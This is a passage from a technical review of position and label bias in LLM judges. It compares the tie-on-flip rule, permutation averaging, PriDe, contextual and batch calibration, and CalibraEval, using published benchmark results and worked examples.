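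In Zheng and colleagues' data, verdicts agreed across orders on 86% of mathematics and coding comparisons but only 42% of writing and 36% of humanities comparisons. The tie-on-flip rule would therefore produce far more ties on open-ended questions than on mathematics and coding. High agreement on mathematics did not guarantee accuracy. When GPT-4 judged ten mathematics questions in both orders, it accepted an incorrect answer in 14 of the 20 judgments.

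*The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence on random variation. Two OpenAI models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, judged each of 29 answer pairs 50 times at a temperature of 1. On average, 13.6% of verdicts differed from the most common verdict for the pair. Yagubyan describes the repeated evaluations as identical but also reports randomising the order of the answers across runs, so part of the 13.6% may be an order effect.

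The pairs were deliberately close, with average scores of 9.3 and 9.4 out of 10. On 14 of the questions, an average of 2.9% of verdicts departed from the majority, compared with 23.6% on the other 15. Setting the temperature to zero reduced the overall figure to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini and 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini. At a temperature of 1, a single run matched the 50-run majority 86.6% of the time, and reaching 95% required a vote over 11 runs.

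The tie-on-flip rule compares two single runs, which disagree with each other more often than one run disagrees with the majority verdict. Yagubyan's rates for each question imply that two randomly chosen runs disagree at least 18% of the time, and the rule would count each disagreement as a tie.

*A Benchmark for Long-Form Medical Question Answering* (2024) reduces this noise before testing for an order effect. GPT-4o and a Claude model each judged every comparison three times in each order, and the researchers compared the majority verdicts from the two orders. The majorities still differed in 17% of 4,800 cases. A majority of three doesn't remove all the noise on a close pair, so some of the 17% may still be chance, but the result is hard to explain by chance alone.

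*Language Model Council* (2024) collects ten verdicts from each judge in each order, five for each of two wordings of the prompt. It pairs every verdict from one order with every verdict from the other, making 100 combinations, and records whether each inconsistent combination favours the first or the second position. This design would allow a direct comparison of disagreement within one order and disagreement between orders, but the consistency score counts a mismatch the same way whether chance or position caused it. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) proposes a single index that covers both causes by design. Such an index measures how unstable a judge is, but an evaluator who wants to fix the instability needs to know the cause.

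Newer judges still have this problem. *LLMAdBench* (2026), a benchmark of advertising in chatbot answers, ran eight judges in both orders. On average, 31.4% of verdicts changed after the swap, and the most consistent judge changed 24.4%. The strict rule would count nearly a third of these comparisons as ties because the two orders disagreed.

### What the ties concealed in 2023

Zheng and colleagues' results show how two very different judges can look alike when flips are counted as ties. For the swap test, they made pairs of near-identical answers by calling GPT-3.5 twice on each MT-Bench question. They measured agreement with humans on about 3,000 Chatbot Arena votes, once with ties included and flips counted as ties, and once with only the votes where both the judge and the human had picked a winner.

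| Judge | Same result in both orders, near-identical answers | Agreement with humans, decided votes only | Number of decided votes | Agreement with humans, ties included |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 65.0% | 87% | 1,944 | 64% |
| GPT-3.5 | 46.2% | 83% | 1,567 | 54% |
| Claude-v1 | 23.8% | 84% | 1,475 | 53% |

On decided votes, Claude-v1 was only three points behind GPT-4, but it was far less stable in the swap test and so decided fewer votes. GPT-4's verdict matched a human's choice of winner on about 1,690 votes (87% of 1,944), and Claude-v1's on about 1,240. Claude-v1 made up a little of the gap on ties, where, working back from the percentages, it matched a human about 380 times, compared with about 270 for GPT-4.

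On the first turn of the MT-Bench questions, GPT-4 and Claude-v1 each had 85% agreement on decided votes. But GPT-4 had 859 decided votes and Claude-v1 had 648, and with ties included, agreement was 66% for GPT-4 and 54% for Claude-v1. Someone who saw only the 85% figures would have no reason to prefer GPT-4.

Renaming the assistants removed much of Claude-v1's apparent bias toward the first position and raised its consistency on near-identical answers from 23.8% to 56.2%. The names, rather than the answers, had therefore caused flips on about a third of the pairs. The tie-on-flip rule would have recorded each of those flips as if the two answers were equally good.

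The paper's best-known claim, that GPT-4 agrees with humans more than 80% of the time, also depends on leaving out ties. With ties and flips included, first-turn agreement on MT-Bench was 66%. Agreement between humans fell similarly, from 81% to 63%, so GPT-4 still matched the human level. But among votes that weren't ties, GPT-4's agreement with humans rose from 70% for closely matched models to nearly 100% for very unequal ones, so a judge that turns its close calls into ties gets a higher score on the remaining votes.

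Reducing the number of flips did not necessarily improve a judge. Adding three examples of good judgments to the prompt raised GPT-4's consistency on near-identical answers from 65.0% to 77.5%, but its agreement with humans stayed about the same.

### Five judges with and without the swap

Soumik (2026) tested the rule on five more recent judges. This study is also called *Judging the Judges* but is separate from the one by Shi and colleagues. Each judge gave verdicts in one order and then under the tie-on-flip rule, on 400 pairs from MT-Bench and 200 from LLMBar, a benchmark in which one answer is clearly better but the other has superficial appeal. The tie columns refer to MT-Bench.

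| Judge | MT-Bench, one order | MT-Bench, tie-on-flip | Ties, one order | Ties, tie-on-flip | LLMBar, one order | LLMBar, tie-on-flip |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.0% | 66.7% | 3.0% | 13.5% | 83.5% | 76.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 58.0% | 58.8% | 24.5% | 32.8% | 74.0% | 70.0% |
| GPT-4o | 65.0% | 66.5% | 3.5% | 21.2% | 73.4% | 62.3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 65.0% | 68.0% | 3.5% | 16.8% | 66.5% | 60.0% |
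| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63.5% | 68.2% | 4.3% | 12.8% | 80.0% | 78.5% |

Agreement with the gold labels rose for all five judges on MT-Bench and fell for all five on LLMBar. On MT-Bench, only Gemini 2.5 Flash's gain was statistically significant before correction for the number of comparisons, and none was significant afterward. The LLMBar losses for Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B remained significant after the correction.

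Only MT-Bench has pairs labeled as ties, which explains much of this. Humans called 24% of its pairs ties, so a judge can earn a point there by declaring one. Every LLMBar pair has a better answer, and Soumik gives a point only for an exact match, so a tie on LLMBar is always wrong.

Under this scoring, the rule can't raise accuracy on LLMBar if the first of the two calls returns the same verdict as the single-order test, which is likely at the low temperature of 0.1 that Soumik used. The second call can't correct a wrong verdict, and accuracy falls whenever it turns a right verdict into a tie.

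The size of the losses fits this explanation. If a judge is equally accurate in both orders and declares no outright ties, its loss is half its flip rate. The LLMBar losses would then imply the following flip rates, shown beside the ties that the rule added on MT-Bench:

| Judge | Loss on LLMBar (points) | Implied flip rate on LLMBar | Ties added on MT-Bench (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7.5 | 15% | 10.5 |
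| Claude Sonnet 4 | 4.0 | 8% | 8.3 |
| GPT-4o | 11.1 | 22% | 17.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 6.5 | 13% | 13.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.5 | 3% | 8.5 |

The implied flip rates are ordinary, so the scoring could account for the entire loss. Without counts of ties on LLMBar, this remains an estimate. Under the same assumptions, scoring each tie as half a point would bring the expected loss to zero.

Soumik argues against half points because users of AI judges need a definite verdict. That is a good reason to avoid the tie-on-flip rule when a pipeline needs a winner, but it doesn't show that judging both orders made the judges worse at recognising the better answer. Soumik attributes the loss to the rule discarding correct verdicts on clear-cut cases. It does discard those, but it also discards wrong verdicts, and the scoring gives no credit for that.

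On MT-Bench, the added ties were partly informative. Of the 53 ties the rule added for Llama 3.3 70B, 26 turned a wrong verdict into a right one, which can only happen when the humans had also called a tie (again assuming that the first call repeated the single-order verdict). Another 14 replaced a right verdict, and 13 replaced one wrong verdict with another. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, 19 of the 42 added ties matched a human tie. The match rates were 49% for Llama and 45% for Gemini, compared with about 24% for ties placed at random. A flip is therefore a sign of a close pair, but about half of these flips occurred on pairs where humans preferred one of the answers.

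The gains on MT-Bench therefore came from matching human ties, and the rule never helped a judge identify a winner it had missed.

The number of ties depends on the prompt as well as the answers. Under the tie-on-flip rule, Claude Sonnet 4's verdicts counted as ties on 32.8% of MT-Bench pairs with a minimal prompt and on 12.5% with a prompt that asked for step-by-step reasoning and scores on five criteria. Its agreement with humans was 58.8% with the first prompt and 69.5% with the second. Soumik attributes the drop in ties to more consistent verdicts across the two answer orders.

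The counts suggest instead that Claude had mostly stopped declaring ties outright. With the minimal prompt, it declared 98 outright ties before the swap, which added 33 more. With a prompt that asked only for reasoning, it declared 14 outright ties. If the combined prompt had a similar effect, the swap added about 36 of the 50 ties, close to the number it added with the minimal prompt. For three of the other four judges, the combined prompt led to more ties than the minimal one, and for GPT-4o the number was the same.

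Soumik also concludes that position bias is now negligible, because the judges showed almost no preference for either position when the two answers were identical. But identical answers are an easy test for a judge that is allowed to declare a tie. Zheng and colleagues report that even the 2023 judges always called identical answers a tie, although they often changed their verdicts on similar answers when the order was swapped. On Soumik's MT-Bench pairs, the swap raised the share of ties by 8 to 18 percentage points.

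### Which ties are mistakes

A tie can be the right answer, a fair reflection of a close call, or a failure to detect a real difference. In *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention*, Zhao, Wang and Chen (2026) built TraceJudgeBench, a benchmark to distinguish these cases. Its ties come from prompts that instruct the judge to ignore superficial features, not from swapping the answers. The results therefore don't measure the tie-on-flip rule, but they show how to check whether a tie is a mistake.

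In each pair, one answer displays citations or similar signs of evidence and the other is plain. Zhao and colleagues compared three kinds of pairs:

- *Equivalent pairs* have the same content apart from the citations, so a tie is correct.
- *Soft pairs* differ slightly in how specific the explanation is. Both human annotators preferred the plain answer on only 1 of 100 pairs, and at least one of them called a tie on 96%. A tie is a calibrated verdict here, because it reflects a doubt that humans share.
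- *Moderate pairs* have the same correct final answer, but the one with citations leaves out a step in the supporting evidence. Both annotators preferred the plain answer on 91 of 100 pairs. A tie usually means that the judge has lost resolution, the ability to separate answers that really differ.

The judges received prompts at five levels of strictness. Level 0 simply asked for the better answer, and level 1 warned against preferring an answer because it looked well sourced. Level 2 told the judge to ignore citation formatting, length and polish. Level 3 put correctness first but still allowed the judge to break a tie on the completeness of the evidence or the reasoning. Level 4 required a tie whenever both final answers were correct and the same. The table gives the share of moderate pairs that each judge called a tie:

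| Judge | Level 0 | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 1.0% | 1.0% | 98.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.0% | 2.5% | 9.0% | 28.5% | 89.0% |
| DeepSeek V4-Flash | 0.5% | 3.0% | 17.0% | 21.0% | 85.0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.0% | 2.0% | 10.0% | 8.0% | 74.5% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.0% | 0.5% | 3.0% | 57.0% | 48.0% |

The high figures at level 4 mostly show that the judges followed their instructions. Level 3 is more informative because the prompt allowed the judges to use the missing evidence, yet some still called a tie. GPT-5.5 almost never did, so the loss can be avoided even with a strict prompt.

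The loss appeared only on pairs with a real but moderate difference. With strict prompts, GPT-5.5, Claude and DeepSeek called a tie on at least 99.8% of the equivalent pairs, and Zhao and colleagues report accuracy of 93% or more on plainly wrong answers. An evaluator who tested only those two cases would have missed the problem.

Few of these ties match the human labels, which makes the loss clearer. At level 3, Claude tied on 42 of the 100 moderate pairs, but humans had called a tie on only about five of those. DeepSeek tied on 33, and humans had called a tie on about five of those too.

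Claude's figure of 42 pairs is higher than its tie rate of 28.5% because it judged each pair twice, once in each order. The rate is 57 ties in 200 verdicts. If the 42 pairs are those that tied in at least one order, then 15 tied in both orders and 27 in only one. All of Claude's other verdicts at this level picked the better answer. Zheng and colleagues' strict rule would therefore count 42 ties, while JudgeBench's rule, under which a win outweighs a tie, would count 15 and give the other 27 pairs to the better answer.

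Zhao and colleagues also tried a two-step procedure. The judge first rewrote each answer as a structured record that kept the supporting facts and reasoning but left out the citations. It then compared the two records, and picked the better answer on 96.5% to 100% of moderate pairs, depending on the model. However, the records also listed any missing evidence, so the judge may already have done much of the judging while writing them.

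## Permuting the options and dividing out the label prior

Under the tie-on-flip rule, a pair counts as a tie whenever the verdict changes, whatever the cause. If the cause is a steady preference for the letter "A", an evaluator can instead measure that preference, called the label prior, and remove it.

### Place or label

A judge that favours the first answer may be responding to its position or to the letter that labels it. Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2023), who are not the group behind MT-Bench, separated these two effects in *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors*. They tested 20 models on multiple-choice questions, where the same problem arises with four or five short options.

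On MMLU, a benchmark of exam questions in 57 subjects, Llama-30B was right 53.1% of the time. Moving every correct answer to option A raised that to 68.2%, and moving them all to D lowered it to 41.2%. GPT-3.5 was biased towards C instead, scoring 74.2% when C was always correct and 60.9% when D was.

Zheng, Zhou and colleagues measured the imbalance as the standard deviation, in percentage points, of the model's recall for each letter. The recall of "A" is the share of questions the model gets right among those whose correct answer is "A". The standard deviation is zero if the model does equally well at every letter. A simpler measure, how often the model picks each letter, also depends on how the correct answers are distributed among the letters.

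They then changed the labels in two ways:

- *Shuffling the labels* lists the options under letters in a scrambled order, such as B, D, A, C. A letter no longer goes with a fixed place, so an imbalance between letters must come from the letters.
- *Removing the labels* makes the model give the text of the option itself, so an imbalance must come from the places.

The table gives the results for GPT-3.5 on MMLU and on ARC, a set of school science questions.

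| Labels | Imbalance, MMLU | Accuracy, MMLU | Imbalance, ARC | Accuracy, ARC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual order | 5.5 | 67.2% | 3.3 | 84.3% |
| Shuffled | 5.1 | 63.9% | 3.7 | 80.3% |
| Removed | 1.0 | 66.7% | 0.6 | 84.9% |

Most of GPT-3.5's preference was for letters rather than positions. The shuffling result is cleaner evidence of this than the result from removing the labels, which also changed the task from writing a letter to writing out an option. By contrast, removing the labels only reduced Llama-30B's imbalance on MMLU from 8.5 to 7.0, and it increased Llama-2-13B's from 7.5 to 9.6. The increase suggests that Llama-2-13B's preferences for letters and positions had partly cancelled each other out.

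Zheng, Zhou and colleagues advise against removing labels as a remedy, because it usually lowered accuracy. That holds for prompts without worked examples, where average accuracy fell by 2.1 to 7.0 points on the three benchmarks. With five worked examples, it rose on all three. But a judge comparing two long answers still needs some label, because copying out the winner would be impractical.

A judge's verdict may depend more on an answer's position than on its label. In *Mitigating Selection Bias in Large Language Models via Permutation-Aware GRPO*, Zheng, Yuan and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B to give the same verdict in both orders, then changed labels and positions separately. On JudgeBench, the trained model kept its verdict on 79.0% of pairs when only the labels changed, but on 45.5% when only the positions did. Position also mattered more than label on MT-Bench and RewardBench.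 These figures measure the bias that remained after training, so the relative effects of position and label may differ in an untrained judge.

The exception was PreferenceBench, a set of 2,000 answer pairs with detailed criteria. The trained model's verdict stayed the same on 62.8% of these pairs when only the labels changed and on 66.9% when only the positions changed, but on 87.2% when both changed together. One explanation is that the model had opposite preferences for label and position, which cancelled out in the combined swap used in training and which an ordinary swap test would miss.

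### Full and cyclic permutation

Permutation averaging works without knowing whether the label or the place is to blame. The labels stay where they are, and the evaluator moves the options behind them. For an option o and a set I of arrangements, the averaged probability is

P̄(o) = (1/|I|) × the sum, over the arrangements in I, of the probability of the label that o carries.

Full permutation uses every ordering of the options, which takes n! calls for n options. Cyclic permutation uses only the n rotations. For the options W, X, Y and Z, these are WXYZ, XYZW, YZWX and ZWXY, so it takes 4 calls instead of 24. Each option gets each letter label once and appears in each position once. With two options, both methods judge both orders and average the results.

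Zheng, Zhou and colleagues got similar results with other sets of four arrangements that had the same balance. But rotation mostly keeps the same options next to each other. X comes directly after W in three of the four arrangements, so averaging may not remove an effect of the preceding option.

### Estimating the prior from permutations

Zheng, Zhou and colleagues call their own method PriDe, for "debiasing with prior estimation". It treats the probability of a label as the product of a prior for the label and a belief about the option behind it:

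P(label i in arrangement I) = prior(i) × belief(option behind i in I) / Z_I,

where Z_I is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. The prior can be isolated in four steps.

1. Take logarithms. The log-probability of a label becomes log prior(i) + log belief(option behind i) − log Z_I.
2. Average over the n rotations. Every option stands behind every label exactly once, so the average of the belief term is the same for all labels. So is the average of log Z_I. What differs between labels is log prior(i).
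3. Exponentiate the averages and rescale them to add up to 1, an operation called softmax. The result is the prior, which is proportional to the geometric mean of the label's probabilities across the rotations.
4. Divide each observed probability by the prior of its label, and rescale again. What remains is the belief about the options.

The derivation needs no gold labels, but it assumes that the model's belief in each option stays the same when the options are reordered, and that its prior for each label stays the same whichever option the label is attached to. The prior for "A" also includes any preference for the first position, because "A" always labels the first option.

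So far this takes n calls per question, the same as averaging. PriDe saves calls by assuming that questions have similar priors. The evaluator computes priors for a small sample, 5% of the questions in the main tests, and averages them into a global prior. For every other question, the evaluator runs only one arrangement and divides the resulting probabilities by the global prior.

In an example from *SATA-BENCH* (2025), a benchmark of questions with several correct options, the global prior is 0.4 for "A" and 0.2 for each of "B", "C" and "D". On a new question, a model gives the four labels probabilities of 0.5, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.1, so the raw answer is A. Dividing each probability by its label's prior gives 1.25, 1.5, 0.5 and 0.5, which changes the answer to B.

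### The running example

In the running example, the judge gives label A a probability of 0.9 when A is option X and 0.7 when A is option Y. The odds of A are therefore 0.9/0.1 = 9 in the first order and 0.7/0.3 = 2.33 in the second. Their geometric mean is √(9 × 2.33) = 4.58, which corresponds to a prior of 0.82 for A.

Dividing the odds from the first order, 9, by the prior odds of A, 4.58, gives odds of 1.96 in favour of X, or a probability of 0.66. In the other order, X has label B and odds of 0.43, and dividing by the prior odds of B, 1/4.58, again gives 1.96.

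Plain averaging gave 0.60, which differs from PriDe's result because PriDe averages log-odds instead of probabilities. Log-odds stretch the scale near 0 and 1, so the 0.9, which is closer to an end of the scale, affects the average more than the 0.3 does. For two answers, PriDe is the same as the split into preference and position terms in Zhang and colleagues' model. The position term of 1.5 is the logarithm of 4.58.

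For a pair judged in both orders, averaging and PriDe can give different confidences, but they always pick the same winner. Averaging picks X if p1 + p2 is more than 1. PriDe picks X if p1 × p2 is more than (1 − p1) × (1 − p2), which becomes the same condition when you multiply out the brackets.

If the product assumption holds, 0.66 is the judge's underlying probability and 0.60 understates it. But only plain averaging has the squared-error guarantee. Suppose a judge gives X a probability of 0.99 in one order and 0.5 in the other, and Y is actually better. Choosing an order at random gives an expected squared error of 0.62, and plain averaging gives a squared error of 0.56. PriDe gives X a probability of 0.91, which has a squared error of 0.83.

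The geometric mean can also fail when the evaluator has to estimate probabilities by sampling, as Zheng, Zhou and colleagues did with 100 answers per question from GPT-3.5. A label that never comes up gets an estimated probability of zero, which has no logarithm. An arithmetic mean avoids this, and in the running example it gives almost the same prior, 0.80. *One Bias Score, Two Factors* (2026) compares the two estimates across many combinations of model and benchmark and finds that they rank the combinations by strength of label prior in nearly the same order, though this result is less certain for questions with ten options.

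With two labels, dividing by a global prior only moves the decision threshold. Label A wins if its probability is above its prior, 0.82 here, instead of above one half. In the running example, X now wins in both orders, since 0.9 is above the threshold and 0.7 is below it. But if A gets 0.95 in one order and 0.90 in the other, the verdict still flips, so this correction, unlike averaging both orders, can fail the swap test.

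### What the 2023 tests found

Zheng, Zhou and colleagues compared PriDe with cyclic permutation on MMLU, ARC and CommonsenseQA, which has five-option questions about everyday knowledge. The models they tested, from the Llama, Vicuna, Falcon and GPT-3.5 families, are now outdated, but the comparison shows why permutation helps.

On average, cyclic permutation raised accuracy by 4.9 points on MMLU, 5.7 on ARC and 7.9 on CommonsenseQA, while PriDe raised it by 1.2, 1.3 and 1.7. PriDe came much closer to cyclic permutation in removing bias. It achieved 65% of cyclic permutation's reduction in imbalance on ARC and 62% on CommonsenseQA, but less than a quarter of its accuracy gain on either.

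Most of the accuracy gained by permuting probably comes from reading each question four or five times, rather than from removing a preference for a letter. For Llama-30B on MMLU, PriDe cut the imbalance from 8.5 to 3.6 and cyclic permutation cut it to 3.2, which is nearly the same, but accuracy rose by 0.9 points with PriDe and by 4.1 with permutation.

The changed answers fit this account. PriDe changed 11.8% of Llama-30B's answers, mostly ones the model had been unsure of. Of these changes, 31% turned a wrong answer into a right one and 25% did the reverse. Cyclic permutation changed 24.6% of the answers, including confident ones. Of these changes, 41% turned a wrong answer into a right one and 24% did the reverse.

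### When one prior does not fit every item

Zheng, Zhou and colleagues got similar priors whether they used 2% or 20% of the questions. They take this as a sign that different questions have similar priors. The result does show that a small sample is enough to estimate the average prior, but that average can be stable even when the priors for individual questions vary widely.

Suppose the prior for A is 0.9 on half the pairs and 0.5, meaning no bias, on the other half. The global prior is then 0.7, so the corrected judge picks A only when A's original probability is above 0.7. If the judge gives A a probability of 0.6 on an unbiased pair, A should win, but the correction picks B. If it gives A 0.8 on a biased pair, B should win, but A still does.

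Something like this may have happened to Llama-2-70B, which already had little bias. PriDe raised its imbalance on MMLU from 4.1 to 5.7, although permuting every question lowered it to 2.5.

The prior also depends on the prompt and the subject. Llama-30B chose the letter C too rarely without worked examples and too often with five. A prior estimated in one subject reduced the imbalance in another, but sometimes lowered accuracy slightly when the subjects were very different, so Zheng, Zhou and colleagues recommend re-estimating it when the questions change. The same caution applies to judges, because their position bias also changes from task to task.

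### Priors from content-free inputs

An older approach, from *Calibrate Before Use* (Zhao, Wallace and colleagues, 2021), uses no permutations. The paper tested GPT-3 on tasks such as classifying film reviews as positive or negative from a few examples in the prompt. Reordering the same four examples could change a small version's accuracy from 54.3% to 93.4%. The model favoured labels that appeared often in the prompt or near its end, and words that are common in general. When it sorted texts into 14 equally frequent topics, GPT-3 chose "book" 11 times as often as "artist".

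Zhao, Wallace and colleagues' remedy, contextual calibration, replaces the review with a content-free input such as "N/A". An unbiased model should rate it 50% positive, but with one prompt GPT-3 gave 61.8%. The evaluator then divides each label's probability on a real review by that label's probability on the content-free input. A review rated 60% positive and 40% negative gets 0.60/0.618 = 0.97 for positive and 0.40/0.382 = 1.05 for negative, so the verdict becomes negative. They averaged over three content-free inputs, one of them an empty string, and the correction raised accuracy by up to 30 points.

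The correction again amounts to a new threshold, and the choice of threshold can matter a lot. For one film-review prompt, GPT-3 was right on 94% of the validation reviews when the cut-off for "positive" was 0.68 instead of 0.50.

Two empty answers are not a neutral input for a judge. Zhou, Wan and colleagues (2023), in *Batch Calibration*, found this problem in tasks that relate two texts. In one, the model decides whether a sentence contains the answer to a question. When both texts are "N/A", the model leans towards "yes" because they match, not because of a label prior. Contextual calibration then lowered the accuracy of PaLM 2-S, a Google model, from 81.2% to 56.9%. Using random words from the task's own texts as the content-free input instead raised it only to 65.6%.

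Similarly, a pairwise judge's preference between two copies of "N/A" may reflect how it handles a meaningless comparison rather than its bias toward the letter A when it compares real answers.

### Priors from batch averages

Zhou and colleagues estimate the prior from the real inputs instead. In batch calibration, the prior for a label is its average probability over a batch of M inputs:

prior(j) = (1/M) × [P(j | x_1) + … + P(j | x_M)].

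The evaluator then divides by the estimated label prior, as before. This takes no extra calls or gold labels, and about ten inputs were enough for good results. Over 13 language tasks, average accuracy rose from 66.2% to 74.4% for PaLM 2-S and from 75.2% to 81.1% for the larger PaLM 2-L. Contextual calibration reached 62.4% and 77.8% on the same two models.

Batch calibration assumes that the better answer is behind each label equally often. If A's average probability is 0.7, the method attributes the whole excess over 0.5 to bias, but the better answer could equally have been behind A more often. *Generative Calibration for In-context Learning* (2023), which sets the threshold on the same principle, names this assumption as its main limitation, since real data often have uneven labels.

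A judge with no bias at all can show the damage. A new chatbot and an old one answer 100 questions, the new one is always in slot A, and it gives the better answer on 80. The judge is right every time, though with varying confidence:

| Pairs | Better answer | Probability of A | Verdict before | Verdict after batch calibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | New chatbot (A) | 0.9 | A | A |
| 30 | New chatbot (A) | 0.6 | A | B |
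| 20 | Old chatbot (B) | 0.2 | B | B |

The average probability of A is 0.67, so A now needs more than 0.67 to win. The 30 narrow wins become losses, which lowers the new chatbot's win rate from 80% to 50% and the judge's accuracy from 100% to 70%.

Putting each pair in random order removes the problem. The new chatbot is then in slot B half the time, where this judge would give A 0.1, 0.4 and 0.8 in the three groups. The average over all pairs is close to 0.5, so the correction changes almost nothing, as it should for an unbiased judge. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2024) favour pairwise judging for the same reason in *Aligning with Human Judgement*, since random placement spreads the winners evenly over the labels whatever the quality of the systems.

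That is true on average, but small batches can be uneven. When the order is random, the better answers in a batch of ten split 7–3 or more unevenly between A and B about a third of the time. Running both orders of each pair in the batch balances them exactly, and PriDe's permutations do the same. In the example above, an unbiased judge that gives A a probability of 0.9 in one order gives it 0.1 in the other, so the estimated prior is exactly 0.5 even if the new chatbot wins every time.

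*When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) describes a similar problem with a judge's preferences about presentation, such as favoring longer answers. Comparison data cannot separate the effect of such a preference from that of quality, so a "debiased" score reflects whatever the evaluator assumed about the preference. Label bias is easier to correct because the evaluator can move the labels without changing the answers.

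Scores from 1 to 5 are also harder to correct, because the right scores need not be evenly spread. Liu, Zhou and colleagues rescaled the judge's probabilities to match the spread of human ratings. The average error fell from 1.62 to 1.16 points on HANNA, the collection of stories, but rose from 0.78 to 0.86 on SummEval, the news summaries. They conclude that the judge and humans differ mainly in their standards for what kind of text deserves a given score, rather than in a general bias toward certain scores. The HANNA result suggests that this bias mattered too, but most of the error remained on both datasets.

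### CalibraEval

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) designed *CalibraEval* specifically to correct pairwise judges. They doubt PriDe's assumption that a label prior and a belief about the answers combine by multiplication. They learn a function g that turns the observed probability of label A into a corrected one, rather than choosing a formula.

CalibraEval judges each pair in three arrangements. Let s0 be the probability of A when X comes first under label A. Let s1 be the probability of A when the answers change places but keep their labels, so that X comes second, still labelled A. Let s2 be the probability of A in the ordinary swap, where Y comes first under label A. The function g minimises the sum, over all pairs, of

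[g(s0) + g(s2) − 1]² + [g(s0) − g(s1)]² − λ[g(s0) − g(s2)]².

Each term has a job:

- [g(s0) + g(s2) − 1]² is zero when the ordinary swap leaves X's corrected probability unchanged.
- [g(s0) − g(s1)]² is zero when a change of place alone has no effect.
- −λ[g(s0) − g(s2)]² rewards a difference between the two answers. Without it, g could satisfy the other terms by returning 0.5 for everything. Li, Chen and colleagues set λ to 0.5.

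The function g can take any shape as long as it never decreases, which means that a higher raw probability never gives a lower corrected one.

The objective uses no gold labels, so it rewards stable and decisive verdicts whether or not they are correct. In the running example, s0 is 0.9 and s2 is 0.7. PriDe would turn these into 0.66 and 0.34, which add up to 1 as required. But the objective is even lower if g returns 1 and 0, because the last term rewards the widest possible gap. Having to use the same g for every pair limits this effect, but a corrected probability near 1 is still poor evidence that the judge was sure.

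Because g never decreases, CalibraEval decides a two-way verdict by a threshold on the probability of A, as do PriDe, contextual calibration and batch calibration when they use one prior for all pairs. The methods differ in where they put the threshold, and none can beat the best single threshold. So the criticism of PriDe's product formula matters for the confidence of a verdict, but it matters for the winner only if correcting the formula would move the threshold.

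Li, Chen and colleagues tested the methods on RewardBench, MT-Bench and PreferenceBench. The table shows how closely a judge's verdicts agree across the different arrangements, measured by Fleiss's kappa and averaged over the three benchmarks. Kappa is multiplied by 100, so 100 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce.

| Judge | No correction | "N/A" inputs | Random words | PriDe | CalibraEval |
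|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 31.1 | 25.3 | 33.2 | 37.4 | 39.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 23.6 | 20.1 | 26.6 | 23.7 | 27.6 |
| Qwen-14B | 28.7 | 11.1 | 29.9 | 30.2 | 35.7 |
| Qwen-72B | 77.5 | 72.7 | 68.4 | 77.9 | 80.0 |
| ChatGPT | 40.7 | 36.5 | 33.3 | 44.0 | 45.8 |
| GPT-4o | 78.1 | 75.4 | 72.1 | 77.5 | 78.5 |

Contextual calibration with "N/A" made all six judges less consistent than no correction at all, which supports the concern about empty answers. CalibraEval improved consistency the most for every judge, but only slightly for the strongest ones. Even after correction, the four weaker judges remained far from consistent.

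CalibraEval has an advantage in this comparison because it directly optimises agreement between arrangements, which is also what the table measures. Li, Chen and colleagues also fitted g on the whole test set, without its gold labels. For ChatGPT, fitting on a random 10% of the pairs kept more than 85% of the improvement, so fitting on the whole set accounts for only part of the result.

Accuracy against the gold labels is a more independent check. With Llama-3-8B, Qwen-14B and ChatGPT as judges, CalibraEval was 0.3 to 3.6 points more accurate than the uncorrected judge across all three benchmarks. Its lead over PriDe was under one point in seven of the nine model-benchmark pairs.

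### The two corrections on newer judges

Zheng, Yuan and colleagues used PriDe and CalibraEval as baselines for their training method in 2026. They estimated both corrections on a small set of pairs and tested every pair in both orders. The results for Llama-3.1-8B were:

| Benchmark | Accuracy, raw | Accuracy, PriDe | Accuracy, CalibraEval | Same answer in both orders, raw | Same answer, PriDe | Same answer, CalibraEval |
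|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | 59.6% | 65.6% | 62.3% | 25.2% | 46.2% | 42.1% |
| JudgeBench | 35.0% | 49.1% | 49.3% | 34.8% | 16.2% | 15.7% |
| PreferenceBench | 60.8% | 81.6% | 70.4% | 22.6% | 69.1% | 44.4% |
| RewardBench | 60.5% | 65.1% | 60.7% | 31.5% | 52.8% | 34.4% |

PriDe helped a lot on PreferenceBench, where one threshold evidently suited most pairs. Elsewhere, the judge still flipped on about half the pairs or more.

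The apparent 14-point gain on JudgeBench does not reflect better judging. With PriDe, the judge flipped on 84% of the pairs, and accuracy on a flipped pair is always 50%, so its overall accuracy had to be near 50%. A judge that always chose the first answer would have done as well. The raw accuracy of 35.0% is oddly low for a two-way choice, perhaps because some outputs contained no usable verdict.

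PriDe clearly beat CalibraEval on three of these benchmarks, but CalibraEval beat PriDe for the same model in Li, Chen and colleagues' tests. Both methods reduce to a threshold here, so the most likely reason for the difference is how each study estimated that threshold. Li, Chen and colleagues used all the test pairs, while Zheng, Yuan and colleagues used a small sample.

Zheng, Yuan and colleagues also tested two Qwen3 models, but some of the figures for those models contradict each other. Mean accuracy can be at most the both-orders accuracy plus half the flip rate. For Qwen3-8B with PriDe on MT-Bench, that limit is 52.1 + 16.7 = 68.8%, but the reported mean accuracy is 72.6%. The Llama figures for the two corrections satisfy the relation.

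Letting Llama-3.1-8B reason in writing before its verdict improved consistency more than either correction did on three of the four benchmarks. On MT-Bench, the model gave the same answer in both orders on 68.2% of pairs when it reasoned first, compared with 46.2% with PriDe. Training on both orders raised the figure to 88.0%.

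## What repeated judging costs and how the cost can be cut

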